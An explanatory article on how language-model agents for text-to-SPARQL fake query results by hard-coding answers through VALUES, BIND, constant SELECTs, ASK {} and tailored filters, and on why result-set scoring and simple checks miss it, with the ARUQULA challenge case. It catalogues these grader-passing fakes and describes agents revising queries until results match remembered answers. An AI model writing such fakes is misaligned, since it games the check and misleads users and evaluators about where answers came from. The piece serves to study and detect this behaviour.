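# How language-model agents fake query results with hard-coded answers, and why automatic scoring misses it

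## Knowledge graphs, SPARQL and how a generated query is scored

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as three-part statements, and SPARQL is the standard language for querying one. Text-to-SPARQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a SPARQL query. Most recent systems use a large language model, often as an agent that calls search tools, reads what they return and chooses its next step. Researchers usually grade such a system by running the query it submits and comparing the returned rows with those of a reference query. A model that already knows or guesses the answer can pass this check by writing the answer into the query, so that the rows match even though the answer didn't come from the database.

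### Triples and queries

Many knowledge graphs follow the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). In W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) the basic unit is the triple, which consists of a subject, a predicate and an object. The predicate gives the relation between the other two. A set of triples makes a graph, because the object of one triple can be the subject of the next. Here are three triples in the usual shorthand:

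```
dbr:Leipzig        dbo:mayor       dbr:Burkhard_Jung .
dbr:Leipzig        dbo:country     dbr:Germany .
dbr:Burkhard_Jung  dbo:birthPlace  dbr:Siegen .
```

Each of these names is short for an IRI, a web-style identifier that picks out one entity or predicate. For example, `dbr:Leipzig` stands for `http://dbpedia.org/resource/Leipzig`. DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, forms an entity's IRI from the title of its Wikipedia article, so anyone who knows the title can usually guess the IRI. Wikidata, a graph that volunteers edit directly, uses numbers instead, which a person or model has to look up or remember. Leonhard Euler is Q7604 there, and the predicate "doctoral advisor" is P184. The object of a triple can also be a plain value such as a date, a number or a piece of text.

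The official version of the query language is still W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013). Its successor, W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), is a working draft. The following query works in either version and finds the mayor of Leipzig:

```
PREFIX dbr: <http://dbpedia.org/resource/>
PREFIX dbo: <http://dbpedia.org/ontology/>
SELECT ?mayor
WHERE {
  dbr:Leipzig dbo:mayor ?mayor .
}
```

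The two PREFIX lines only define abbreviations. The SELECT line names the result's column, and a word that starts with a question mark is a variable. The braces after WHERE contain a triple pattern, which is a triple with a variable in one or more of its three places. The database engine finds every triple in the graph that fits the pattern and returns what is in the variable's place. On the three triples above, the query returns one row, `dbr:Burkhard_Jung`. If the graph has no mayor for Leipzig, the query returns no rows.

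Longer questions need more patterns. Adding the line `?mayor dbo:birthPlace ?place .` and selecting `?place` would give the mayor's birthplace. Both patterns contain `?mayor`, so the engine keeps only combinations of matches in which `?mayor` has the same value.

### VALUES, BIND and FILTER

Three other clauses come up constantly in ordinary queries, and an agent can also misuse each of them. VALUES puts a small table of data into the query itself. Suppose someone wants the mayors of Leipzig, Dresden and Chemnitz (the PREFIX lines stay the same from here on):

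```
SELECT ?city ?mayor
WHERE {
  VALUES ?city { dbr:Leipzig dbr:Dresden dbr:Chemnitz }
  ?city dbo:mayor ?mayor .
}
```

The engine joins the three cities with the matches from the graph, so a city without a recorded mayor does not appear in the result. In a W3C example of the same effect, a query lists two books but the data contains only one of them, so only that book is returned.

BIND gives a variable a value, which the engine usually calculates from data it has just matched. A question about population density needs a ratio that the graph may not store:

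```
SELECT ?city ?density
WHERE {
  ?city dbo:populationTotal ?people .
  ?city dbo:areaTotal ?area .
  BIND (?people / ?area AS ?density)
}
```

FILTER removes rows that fail a test. For a question about bridges that opened after 2000, the query would match each bridge with its opening year and then add `FILTER (?year > 2000)`.

In all these cases the constants (the three cities, the year 2000) come from the question, and the answer comes from the graph. Human experts write such queries too. *SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) draws 320 questions and queries from a Wikidata help forum. One question is about Euler's academic ancestors and descendants, and its reference query uses VALUES to pass in Euler's identifier. An agent has equally good reasons to use the clause. *SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) describes an agent that is asked where both *The Call of the Wild* and *White Fang*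 take place. It lists the two novels in VALUES and keeps the settings they share. So a VALUES clause on its own is not evidence of a fake, and a reader has to check where its contents came from.

### Why anyone wants the query

A chatbot can name the mayor of Leipzig without writing a SPARQL query, but a query is more useful than the bare answer, partly because someone can check it. The reader can see which entity and predicate the system chose, and notice, for example, that it looked up where a film was shot when the user asked where the story is set. In the SAGA paper, Zhang and Tsuda call the explicit query "a verifiable reasoning artifact".

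The user can also run the query again after the next election, and it will return the new mayor if someone has updated the graph. Wikidata held about 15 billion facts in 2024, and Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows by a billion triples a year, so a stored answer can go out of date quickly. A query can also return answers that are too long to recite, such as a list of the actors who graduated from Harvard.

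Private data is perhaps the strongest case for querying a graph. A company's internal records would not normally be in a language model's training data, but the model can write a query for them once it has the names the database uses. Some owners cannot let such data leave their own machines. *AutoSchema* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) therefore ran its agents on locally hosted models with downloadable weights, so that both the exploration of the graph and the final query could stay in-house. All of these benefits depend on the query drawing its answer from the graph. If the name Burkhard Jung is typed into the query, the query will still return that name after he has left office.

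### How an agent arrives at a query

Writing SPARQL from memory is hard, even for a model that knows the syntax well. In *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) give the example of asking who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. To answer this from Wikidata, the query writer must know that "governor of Ohio" is a single entity with the identifier Q17989863, and that the relation "position held" has start and end dates. The query must compare these dates with the end of 2011, and the end date must be optional because the person might still be in office. Walter and Bast expect a model without tools to invent an identifier and almost certainly get it wrong.

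Tools solve much of this. Liu and colleagues' agent, also called SPINACH, imitates how a human expert works and has five possible actions. It can search Wikidata for a name and get back candidate identifiers, open an entity's entry to see which facts the graph holds about it, fetch examples of how the graph uses a predicate, run a query, or stop. Before each action the model writes a short thought, and after each action the program adds the outcome to the history that the model reads at the next step.

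In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find the instruments played by people who studied at the University of Washington and have ties to its music school, with a count for each instrument. Its first full query fails because it contains an identifier that the model made up and never checked. The agent then runs simpler queries, opens an entry, finds the mistake and writes a working query, taking 13 actions in all. When the researchers removed the search action, the agent's average score on their development questions fell from 46.4 to 25.3 out of 100.

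SPINACH's stop action submits the last query the agent ran, so the model always has the result before it submits, though for a long result it gets only the first and last five rows. If the model tries to stop after a query that returned nothing, the program sends it back to an earlier point in the exploration to continue from there. In GRASP, the model submits its final query through a separate answer function, together with an answer in plain language, but it can run any number of drafts first. AutoSchema's agent also treats an empty result or an error as a cue to revise, and after two failed attempts at the same subproblem its instructions call for a different predicate, source or tool.

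This feedback makes agents good at the task. Liu and colleagues observed that the model could recognise implausible results, such as a long list of entities for a question about "the oldest". But a model can also keep revising its query until the result looks right, and a result can look right because it matches the answer the model would have given without the query.

Some systems have no such loop. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARQL-LLM, which collects example queries and information about the graph's structure in advance and then makes a fixed number of calls to the model.

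### How an evaluator scores the result

A benchmark pairs each question with a gold query, which its creators treat as correct. Equivalent queries can look quite different, so comparing their text would penalise many good answers. Evaluators mostly compare results instead, a method called result-set scoring. *Preface of the First International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge (TEXT2SPARQL’25)* (Marx, do Carmo and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure used in TEXT2SPARQL, a public competition for systems that turn questions into queries. Each system returns a query. The organisers run it and the gold query on the database, turn both results into lists and compare the lists. They have the text of the submitted query but don't use it in scoring.

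The comparison gives two numbers. Precision is the share of the returned rows that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct rows that the system returned. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If the gold query returns 4 rows and the system's query returns 5, of which 3 are right, precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a query that returned every entity in the graph would have perfect recall but an F1 near zero. Evaluators average F1 over all questions. Many also report exact match, the share of questions on which the two results are identical, and this example would count as a miss.

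Marx and colleagues use nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) for questions where row order matters, such as a ranking of cities by size. nDCG gives a correct row less credit the further down the list it appears, then divides the total by the score for the ideal order.

An empty result scores zero whenever the gold query returns something, even if the submitted query was nearly right. Empty results are common. When Zhang and Tsuda reran the SPINACH agent with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B for their SAGA paper, 75.5% of its queries on one Wikidata benchmark returned nothing. Their own agent, which hides predicates that do not fit the entity's type, reduced this to 27.0%. This scoring gives full marks to a hard-coded correct answer but may give zero to a genuine query with one wrong predicate.

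Evaluators have mostly worried about result-set scoring being too strict. Liu and colleagues adapted F1 so that extra columns don't lower the score. If a question asks which county in South Dakota has the most people, a system may return the county's population alongside its name and still get full marks. Even so, in a sample of 20 failures, they found a case where the agent lost credit for giving a full date when the question asked only for the year. Walter and Bast report "unfairly low" scores for queries that read an ambiguous question in a different but reasonable way, or that differ from the gold query only in how many rows they allow.

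The opposite error, giving credit to a query that didn't retrieve its answer from the graph, is a case of specification gaming, which means literally meeting a goal or metric without doing the task it stands for. When developers also use the metric as the reward for training the model, this is usually called reward hacking. As used here, neither term implies that the model meant to deceive anyone. A model may type in an answer because its instructions lead it to return something, or because it doesn't distinguish between knowing a fact and looking it up.

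To hard-code a correct answer, the agent must already have one. It may have found the answer while exploring the graph, or it may rely on model memory (often called parametric knowledge), which is the facts a language model learned in training and can state without looking them up. How many answers a model can supply from memory depends heavily on the questions. Liu and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got 90.5% of answers exactly right on WebQuestionsSP, a popular benchmark of fairly simple questions. Their own dataset covers more obscure facts. On its test questions, the later GPT-4o got no answers exactly right without access to the graph, and its average F1 was 4.0 out of 100. On a benchmark like WebQuestionsSP, a model could supply most of the expected answers without running a query.

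## The forms a faked query takes, and why comparing results cannot detect them

The question "Who is the mayor of the biggest city in Saxony?" takes two steps to answer. Saxony is a state in eastern Germany. Its biggest city is Leipzig, and Leipzig's mayor is Burkhard Jung. A graph of three cities contains everything the question needs:

```
dbr:Leipzig    dbo:federalState     dbr:Saxony ;
               dbo:populationTotal  620000 ;
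               dbp:mayor            dbr:Burkhard_Jung .
dbr:Dresden    dbo:federalState     dbr:Saxony ;
               dbo:populationTotal  570000 ;
               dbp:mayor            dbr:Dirk_Hilbert .
dbr:Chemnitz   dbo:federalState     dbr:Saxony ;
               dbo:populationTotal  250000 ;
               dbp:mayor            dbr:Sven_Schulze .
```

A semicolon means the next line has the same subject, so these are nine triples. The population figures are approximate. DBpedia uses the prefix `dbp:` for predicates it copies from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles and `dbo:` for a tidier, standardised set.

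### Three queries that return the same mayor

An honest query finds the cities in Saxony, sorts them from largest to smallest and keeps the first one's mayor:

```
SELECT ?mayor
WHERE {
  ?city dbo:federalState dbr:Saxony .
  ?city dbo:populationTotal ?people .
  ?city dbp:mayor ?mayor .
}
ORDER BY DESC(?people)
LIMIT 1
```

An agent that already has Leipzig as the biggest city can leave out the comparison:

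```
SELECT ?mayor
WHERE {
  dbr:Leipzig dbp:mayor ?mayor .
}
```

An agent that already has the mayor's name can leave out the graph:

```
SELECT ?c
WHERE {
  BIND (dbr:Burkhard_Jung AS ?c)
}
```

Gerber, Bühmann and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Sparql Agent*, use this question and both shortcuts to illustrate a problem with an agent they built.

On the three-city graph, all three queries return `dbr:Burkhard_Jung`. (The last one names its column `?c`, which makes no difference to a score that compares only values.) They come apart when the graph changes. Suppose that Leipzig elects Erika Mustermann, the German Jane Doe, or that Dresden grows to 650,000 inhabitants, or that someone deletes every triple:

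| Graph | Honest query | Leipzig typed in | Mayor typed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Burkhard Jung | Burkhard Jung | Burkhard Jung |
| Leipzig has a new mayor | Erika Mustermann | Erika Mustermann | Burkhard Jung |
| Dresden has outgrown Leipzig | Dirk Hilbert | Burkhard Jung | Burkhard Jung |
| Empty | no rows | no rows | Burkhard Jung |

The query with Leipzig typed in stays correct when the city elects a new mayor, but not when Dresden's population overtakes Leipzig's. A user who only wants the mayor's name today gets the right answer, but someone who reruns the query after the population change gets the wrong person and no warning. The query is a partial fake because it looks up the mayor but skips the harder step of finding the city.

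The BIND query is a constant query, meaning it returns the same result on every database. It returns a row even on an empty graph because, under W3C's rules for SPARQL, an empty pair of braces matches any graph with one solution in which no variable has a value. BIND adds the value Burkhard Jung to that solution, which becomes the row returned.

### Other ways to write in the answer

VALUES does the same job for longer answers. If the question asks for the mayors of all the cities in Saxony, the agent can type in the whole list:

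```
SELECT ?mayor
WHERE {
  VALUES ?mayor { dbr:Burkhard_Jung dbr:Dirk_Hilbert dbr:Sven_Schulze }
}
```

A number is easier still. Two cities in the graph have more than 500,000 inhabitants, and a query can return that count without counting anything:

```
SELECT (2 AS ?count)
WHERE {}
```

For yes/no questions, SPARQL has the ASK form, which returns true if its pattern has at least one match. The query `ASK {}` always returns true because the empty pattern always matches, so it gives the right answer to "Is Leipzig bigger than Dresden?" and to any other question whose answer is yes. For questions whose answer is no, `ASK { FILTER (false) }` returns false on every graph. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) describe a similar fake in SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables. It is a query padded with the condition `WHERE 1 = 1` and submitted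 with an answer that is always "yes". They also built test queries that deliberately return no rows. The result of such a query matches whenever the gold query returns nothing, whether that is the right answer or a mistake in the benchmark.

Some fakes do touch the graph. This one returns Burkhard Jung as long as the graph contains any city in Saxony:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?mayor
WHERE {
  BIND (dbr:Burkhard_Jung AS ?mayor)
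  ?city dbo:federalState dbr:Saxony .
}
```

The Saxony pattern makes the query look relevant, but it shares no variable with the BIND clause, so it doesn't affect which mayor the query returns. DISTINCT removes the duplicates that the three matching cities would otherwise produce.

An agent can also retrieve genuine rows and then remove all but the ones it expects:

```
SELECT ?mayor
WHERE {
  ?city dbp:mayor ?mayor .
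  FILTER regex(str(?mayor), "Burkhard")
}
```

The function `regex` tests whether text fits a pattern, and `str` turns the IRI into text so that `regex` can test it. The answer does come from the graph here, but the agent had to know it already to choose the filter. In *ARUQULA*, Brei, Bühmann and colleagues (2025) found such filters, on labels and on IRIs, in their agent's queries. DBpedia classes some associations of countries, such as the Commonwealth, as countries, so they approved of a filter that excluded organisations when the agent was asked about the ten most populated countries. That filter follows from what a country is, and it would work equally well on an association the agent had never come across.

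The filter doesn't have to contain a name. Replacing the regex with a population test, `FILTER (?people > 600000)`, leaves only Leipzig's mayor on the original graph. The number 600,000 doesn't appear in the question, and an agent could find it by raising the threshold until one row remained.

### Memory or an earlier query

Brei and colleagues attribute some of their agent's faked answers to the model's memory. An agent can also see the answer while exploring the database and hard-code it, which Rai and colleagues call "literal smuggling". The submitted query can be identical in both cases, so only a log of the agent's steps can show where the answer came from.

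Hard-coded answers go wrong in different ways depending on their source. An answer copied from the graph matched the graph when it was copied. An answer from the model's memory reflects its training data, which may be newer or older than the graph. According to Brei and colleagues, the DBpedia data in the TEXT2SPARQL challenge dates from October 2015, so a model that correctly names a country's current president could fail there. Burkhard Jung has been mayor since 2006, so memory and the old snapshot agree on him. A company's private graph is not in the training data, so a hard-coded answer there almost certainly comes from exploring the graph or guessing.

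The difference also matters for testing. If a researcher changes Leipzig's mayor in the graph before the agent starts, an agent that copies its answer will copy the new name, while one that relies on memory will still write Burkhard Jung. If the researcher changes the graph after the agent finishes and then runs its query, both fakes fail.

### The constant-query argument

The mayor example is an instance of a general result. Write exec(q, D) for the rows that a query q returns on a database D. Let q\* be the gold query, D the benchmark's graph, and A the rows that q\* returns on it. A result-set score then has this form:

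```
score(q) = S( exec(q, D), exec(q*, D) )
```

S is whatever comparison the evaluator prefers, such as F1 or exact match.

For every finite answer A there is a query c that returns A on every graph. To write it, put each row of A into a VALUES clause. The keyword UNDEF fills any cell that has no value, and an empty list gives an empty answer. If the order of the rows matters, add a column of ranks and sort by it without returning it. For a question that asks for Saxony's two biggest cities in order, with their mayors, the query is:

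```
SELECT ?city ?mayor
WHERE {
  VALUES (?rank ?city ?mayor) {
    (1 dbr:Leipzig dbr:Burkhard_Jung)
    (2 dbr:Dresden dbr:Dirk_Hilbert)
  }
}
ORDER BY ?rank
```

SPARQL results on a finite graph are finite, so the condition on A excludes very little. The construction leaves out only blank nodes, RDF's placeholders for things without a name, because VALUES cannot list them.

On the benchmark's graph, c and q\* both return A. It follows that

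```
score(c) = S(A, A) = score(q*)
```

The gold query gets full marks, so c does too. A stricter comparison doesn't help, because S receives the same two inputs for both queries, and any rule that lowered the score of c would lower the gold query's score equally. An evaluator needs other information to tell them apart, such as the text of the query, the agent's log or the results on a second graph.

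The proof shows that a perfect fake exists for every question, but it does not show how often agents write one. To write one, an agent must first have A, and the query gets longer with every row, so a fake for a question with 5,000 correct answers would be very long. An agent that sees only part of a long result, as SPINACH does, could not copy all 5,000 answers at once.

Database theorists call the underlying question the definability problem. The problem is to decide, given a database and a set of rows, whether any query in a given language returns exactly those rows. *The Complexity of Reverse Engineering Problems for Conjunctive Queries* (Barceló and Romero, 2016) mainly studies this problem for conjunctive queries, which are roughly lists of triple patterns that must all match. For these queries, every algorithm needs at least exponential time on the worst inputs. But the paper excludes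 constants from its queries, to keep results independent of anything outside the database. VALUES allows constants, so a query that returns the given rows always exists and is trivial to find.

A ban on constants would still not guarantee a sensible query. Suppose the toy graph also gave a birthplace for Burkhard Jung and for nobody else. A query for mayors with a recorded birthplace would then return him alone, with no name, city or number typed in. *Defining relations on graphs* (2014) describes an extreme case, in which a defining query essentially rebuilds the whole graph as a set of conditions and then picks out the wanted rows. The paper suggests looking for a notion of "good" queries and asking whether a good query exists.

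Working backwards from a known answer to a query that returns it can be legitimate. Arenas, Diaz and Kostylev, in *Reverse Engineering SPARQL Queries*, study it as a way to help people who don't know SPARQL but can give examples of the results they want. An agent that revises its query until the expected name appears is doing something similar, but it supplied the example itself, and the example may be wrong.

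### Graphs that expose a fake

A second graph reveals a fake if the fake and the gold query return different rows on it. A constant query always returns A, so it fails exactly when the correct answer is no longer A. Changing the mayor of Chemnitz, for instance, would not reveal that the BIND query is fake.

Detecting a hard-coded intermediate step requires a different change to the data. The query with Leipzig typed in still passes on the graph with a new mayor, even though the correct answer has changed. It fails only when Leipzig is no longer the biggest city in Saxony, so the tester has to change the population figures or move Leipzig out of the state. More generally, the tester has to alter the data that the skipped step should have used.

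Filters can fail even when the correct answer stays the same. If Chemnitz elects another mayor named Burkhard, the regex query returns two mayors. If Dresden's population grows to 610,000, Leipzig is still bigger, but the query with the 600,000 threshold returns both cities' mayors.

Rai and colleagues use both kinds of change in their SQL work. They run the agent's final query on the original database, D₀, and on K hidden copies, D₁ to D_K, each with one edit. In the strict version of their reward, a query gets credit only if it matches the gold query everywhere:

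```
C_k = 1 if exec(q, D_k) matches exec(q*, D_k), otherwise 0
R   = C_0 × C_1 × ... × C_K
```

Some edits change the correct answer, to catch hard-coded answers and row identifiers. Others preserve it but add rows that expose ordinary bugs, such as counting the same customer twice. Some queries with hard-coded row identifiers still passed on copies that had kept the same identifiers, a gap similar to the Leipzig case.

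The copies have to stay hidden, because someone who knew all four graphs in the mayor table could write a longer fake that passes on every one of them. SPARQL can test whether a graph contains a particular triple, so the query could check which of the four graphs it is running on and then return the constant for that graph.

A mismatch on a hidden copy doesn't prove that a query is fake. If someone deletes the triple for Leipzig's mayor, the honest query above returns Dirk Hilbert, because it considers only cities with a recorded mayor. A gold query that first chose the biggest city and then looked up its mayor would return nothing. The honest query has a bug, which causes a mismatch on the hidden copy just as a typed-in name would.

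### Three simple checks

Hidden copies take work to build, so an evaluator may want a quicker check. The evaluator could run each query on an empty graph and reject it if it returns anything, search the query's text for the expected answer, or forbid VALUES and BIND. The following table applies these checks to the fakes above and to two honest queries. "Yes" means the check would reject the query.

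| Query | Returns a row, or true, on an empty graph | Contains the answer | Uses VALUES or BIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIND with the mayor's name | yes | yes | yes |
| VALUES list of mayors | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed count of 2 | yes | yes | no |
| `ASK {}` | yes | no | no |
| BIND plus a pattern about Saxony | no | yes | yes |
| Regex on "Burkhard" | no | no | no |
| Population above 600,000 | no | no | no |
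| Leipzig typed in | no | no | no |
| Honest: count the cities above 500,000 | yes | no | no |
| Honest: which is bigger, Leipzig or Dresden? | no | yes | yes |

The empty-graph test catches all the constant queries in the table, but it misses any fake that needs at least one triple in the graph to return its answer. It also rejects legitimate COUNT queries that have no GROUP BY clause. In SPARQL, COUNT applies to groups of rows, and without GROUP BY all the rows form one group. Seaborne (2020), in *SPARQL Grouping and Aggregation with no matches*, explains that this group is supposed to exist even when it has no rows, so the query returns one row containing 0. With GROUP BY, the engine creates a group only when it finds a row to put in it, so an empty graph gives no rows. Seaborne, an editor of the SPARQL 1.1 standard, adds that the standard's formal definition, read literally, gives no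 rows even without GROUP BY, and proposes a correction.

Legitimate queries about missing data have the same problem. A query can answer "Which of these three cities has no recorded mayor?" by listing the cities in VALUES and using NOT EXISTS to test for a missing mayor. On an empty graph, that query should return all three cities.

Running the gold query on the empty graph as well removes these false alarms. A real count query then returns 0, matching the gold query, while one with a hard-coded 2 fails. The empty graph serves as one more changed copy of the data, but it is a weak test because a query that always answers false still passes if the gold query also returns false on an empty graph.

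Searching the text is easy to defeat, even by accident. The same IRI has several spellings, because a query can write it in full or define its own abbreviation. A query can also assemble it from pieces:

```
BIND (IRI(CONCAT("http://dbpedia.org/resource/Burk", "hard_Jung")) AS ?c)
```

Searching a query's text for the expected answer can miss a fake, since a count of 2 could be written as `1 + 1`. It can also flag an honest query. If a question offers a choice between Leipzig and Dresden, the question itself contains the answer, so an honest query normally will too. A match on a small number also means very little.

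No program can determine from the text alone, for every query, whether the result depends on the data. *On the satisfiability problem for SPARQL patterns* (2014) proves that it is undecidable whether a pattern can match anything on any graph, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pattern. Optional patterns and filters that compare a variable with a constant are enough to make the problem undecidable. A program that recognised every constant query could be used to solve this problem for any pattern P. First, run `ASK { P }` on an empty graph. If it returns true, P can match. If it returns false, the query is constant exactly when P can never match, so checking whether the query is constant would settle the question. This limit concerns the worst case, and a person or a program can still easily see that the BIND query with the mayor's name is constant.

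A ban on VALUES and BIND fails because W3C's standard also lets a query assign a value in the SELECT line, as the fixed count does, or in GROUP BY. `SELECT (dbr:Burkhard_Jung AS ?c) WHERE {}` has exactly the same effect as the forbidden BIND query. The ban would also reject good queries, such as the earlier one for population density.

### When a constant is legitimate

The query `dbr:Leipzig dbp:mayor ?mayor` is complete and correct for the question "Who is the mayor of Leipzig?" For the question about Saxony's biggest city, the same query skips the step of finding that city. Whether a query is faked therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer, and a reader cannot tell from its text alone.

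A constant that the question supplies is fine, and almost every query has some. Even the honest query contains `dbr:Saxony`. The agent may well turn "Saxony" into that IRI from memory, but the user has named the thing and the agent only has to identify it. "The biggest city in Saxony", however, only describes a city, and the graph has the populations needed to find which one fits.

Some phrases are borderline. "The Big Apple" looks like a description but works as a name for New York. A question about bridges that opened since German reunification needs the year 1990, which the user did not give and the bridge data may not contain. Most people would accept an agent hard-coding 1990, partly because the date will never change. "The capital of Germany" is harder to classify. Berlin has been the answer since 1990 and will probably remain so, but DBpedia has a predicate for capitals, and a query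 that uses it can be adapted to France by changing one word.

The graph may also lack the data for a step. Without population figures for Saxony, an agent could either return nothing or submit the query with Leipzig typed in. The typed-in version is probably more useful to the person who asked, provided the agent tells them that the choice of Leipzig did not come from the graph.

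## Reports from developers: the ARUQULA agent in the TEXT2SPARQL challenge

The most direct evidence that text-to-SPARQL agents hard-code answers comes from Brei and colleagues at the Institute for Applied Informatics (InfAI) in Leipzig. Their agent, ARUQULA, won two categories of the first TEXT2SPARQL challenge in 2025. When they later compared its results with the gold results, they found that some queries with good scores had imitated the answer instead of retrieving it. The finding is easier to believe because it counts against their own winning entry. They refer to the "frequency" of the behaviour but don't give a count.

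### The challenge and its questions

Each team ran its system as a web service. The organisers sent every service 250 questions over five days, allowed ten minutes per question and graded the queries by result-set scoring.

Two hundred of the questions were about DBpedia, 100 in English and the same 100 in Spanish. The organisers call this set DB25. The other 50, called CK25, were in English and were about a company graph that the software firm eccenca had built from scratch.

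To build DB25, the organisers generated 200 question-query pairs from two older collections, QALD and LC-QuAD, but only 35 returned proper results at the first attempt (Tramp, 2025, *First International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge*). They fixed 65 of the others to reach 100 and reworked ten questions to include more grouping and sorting. Marx and colleagues add that a GPT model rewrote the queries before people checked them. The checks missed a number of mistakes, which several teams noticed when they studied their results.

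The Spanish questions came as a surprise. Berezin, Avdeev and Somov report in *AIRI team in Text2SPARQL challenge* that the organisers did not disclose before the final evaluation that there would be more than one language.

### The agent and its logs

ARUQULA adapts SPINACH, Stanford's Wikidata agent, to other RDF graphs. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that the team chose for its balance of cost and results. Its six tools are SPINACH's, but with separate searches for entities, properties and classes. The agent can take up to 15 steps per question, and it runs its test queries on the team's own copy of the challenge data.

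| Questions | Score | Mean steps | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, English | 0.5485 | 8.3 | 51 s |
| Corporate | 0.4472 | 9.9 | 60 s |
| DBpedia, Spanish | 0.2075 | 10.5 | 66 s |

The score is the average F1 over all questions, with nDCG replacing F1 where the order of the rows matters. ARUQULA scored highest on the English DBpedia questions and on the corporate ones, and came second overall.

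The low Spanish score is weak evidence of the quality of the queries. ARUQULA detected the language of each question and searched for entities in the Spanish edition of DBpedia, which has its own IRIs. The gold queries returned IRIs from the English edition, so an answer that identified the right person could score zero.

The team logged every prompt, response and action. The model chose to stop 203 times, each time right after running a query. For about 50 questions it never chose to stop, so the program extracted a query from the conversation "as a last hail mary".

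Brei and colleagues conclude from the 203 stops that the agent always verifies its final query. This is true in the sense that the model had received the query's result before it stopped, but such a check accepts a fake query that returns the expected name and rejects a genuine one that returns a different name because the data is wrong.

After each test run, the model immediately ran another query about 60% of the time, stopped about a quarter of the time, and went back to searching the graph about one time in seven. The team gives empty results, syntax errors and timeouts as the main reasons for running queries back to back, and leaves a closer analysis for later. In some of these reruns, the model may have changed the query to match an answer it already had. The totals don't show whether this happened, because correcting a typo and adding a name filter each count as one more run.

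### Good queries with low scores, and the reverse

Brei and colleagues found that some good queries scored badly because they returned something other than the gold rows. They also found that some faked queries, which used VALUES or BIND to hard-code the answers, scored well.

Their main example is the question "What are the 10 most populated countries?" It doesn't specify what the result should look like. A system could return the countries' IRIs, their names or both, and it could add the population figures or a column of ranks. All of these would satisfy a person, but the scores differ a great deal. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL-LLM*, explain that the challenge's F1 treats a result with several columns as one flat list of values. The table below works out the F1 for a gold result of ten IRIs, supposing that the system has found the same ten countries:

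| What the query returns | Values returned | Values that match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIs | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| IRIs and populations | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| IRIs, names and populations | 30 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Names only | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| IRIs from the Spanish edition | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |

Extra values of this kind lower precision but not recall, which is consistent with ARUQULA's results in English. Its precision was 0.527 and its recall 0.661, according to Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, in *Graf von Data*, a paper from a rival team. (The InfAI team's own slides have the two numbers the other way round, but the averages over both languages that Marx (2025), in *Results First International Text2SPARQL Challenge*, shows as sample output agree with the rival team's version.)

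The data causes more trouble than the format. DB25's graph has at least four population properties, which all give different results. One of them, `dbo:population`, applies to only seven entities, and ARUQULA never used it. The gold query seems to use `dbo:populationTotal`, but Brei and colleagues found that a property from the Spanish edition was more accurate.

Combining `dbo:populationTotal` with the class `dbo:Country` gives a top ten that consists mostly of associations such as the Commonwealth. ARUQULA often corrected for such faults, and a query with its filter against organisations might look like this, where `a` means "belongs to the class":

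```
SELECT ?country
WHERE {
  ?country a dbo:Country ;
           dbo:populationTotal ?people .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?country a dbo:Organisation }
}
ORDER BY DESC(?people)
LIMIT 10
```

A cruder correction would exclude the unwanted rows by name, with a line such as `FILTER (?country != dbr:Commonwealth_of_Nations)`. This still ranks the remaining countries by the graph's figures, but it fails as soon as someone adds another association to the graph. The crudest correction drops the ranking and lists China, India, the United States and seven others in a VALUES clause. The model could make all three corrections for the same reason, that the first result contained things that are obviously not countries.

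None of these corrections would have scored well if the gold result was the faulty top ten. If most of its ten rows are associations, at most four are countries. A correct list of the ten largest countries would then share at most four rows with it and score an F1 of at most 0.4. The typed-in list would get the same low score as the careful query.

### Mistakes in the gold answers

Other questions had problems similar to the one with the population question. Smeros and colleagues ran their own system on DB25 after the challenge and sorted 43 errors on the English questions by cause. In 20 cases, the system had chosen the wrong one of DBpedia's two sets of predicates and classes, such as `dbp:origin` instead of `dbo:origin`. In 11 cases, they judged their system's query more accurate than the gold query.

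One of the 11 is "Which country has the highest population?" The gold query returns Mudikandam, a village in India, because it doesn't restrict the answer to countries. This copy of DBpedia lists the village's population as 9.2 quintillion, which is about the largest value a signed 64-bit integer can hold, so software probably produced the number. Smeros and colleagues' system restricted its query to countries and got the Commonwealth of Nations. Both answers are wrong, but Mudikandam gets full marks.

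Another question is when Apollo 11 landed on the moon, but the gold query looks up the launch date, 16 July 1969. A model that hard-codes the correct date, 20 July, gets no credit.

The gold query for "How many unique authors have written science fiction novels?" counts an author once for every book, because `SELECT DISTINCT (COUNT(?author) AS ?count)` removes duplicate rows only after counting. Soru and Oyewale (2026), in *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, came across the same question and suspect that the annotators of the 2026 edition fixed several such problems. Brei and colleagues also found gold results that were wrongly empty.

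Other benchmarks have similar faults. In DBLP-QuAD 2.0, which asks about computer science publications, some of the gold queries are themselves constant. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) reports that 122 of the 1,000 test questions have a gold query that only puts an identifier or string from the question into a VALUES clause and returns it.

### Gaming or overcompensation?

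Brei and colleagues call the faked outcomes "an undesirable form of overcompensation". They think the model detects that a result is false and forces the query to return the true answer. They argue that how often this happens shows that both DB25 and the scoring need improvement.

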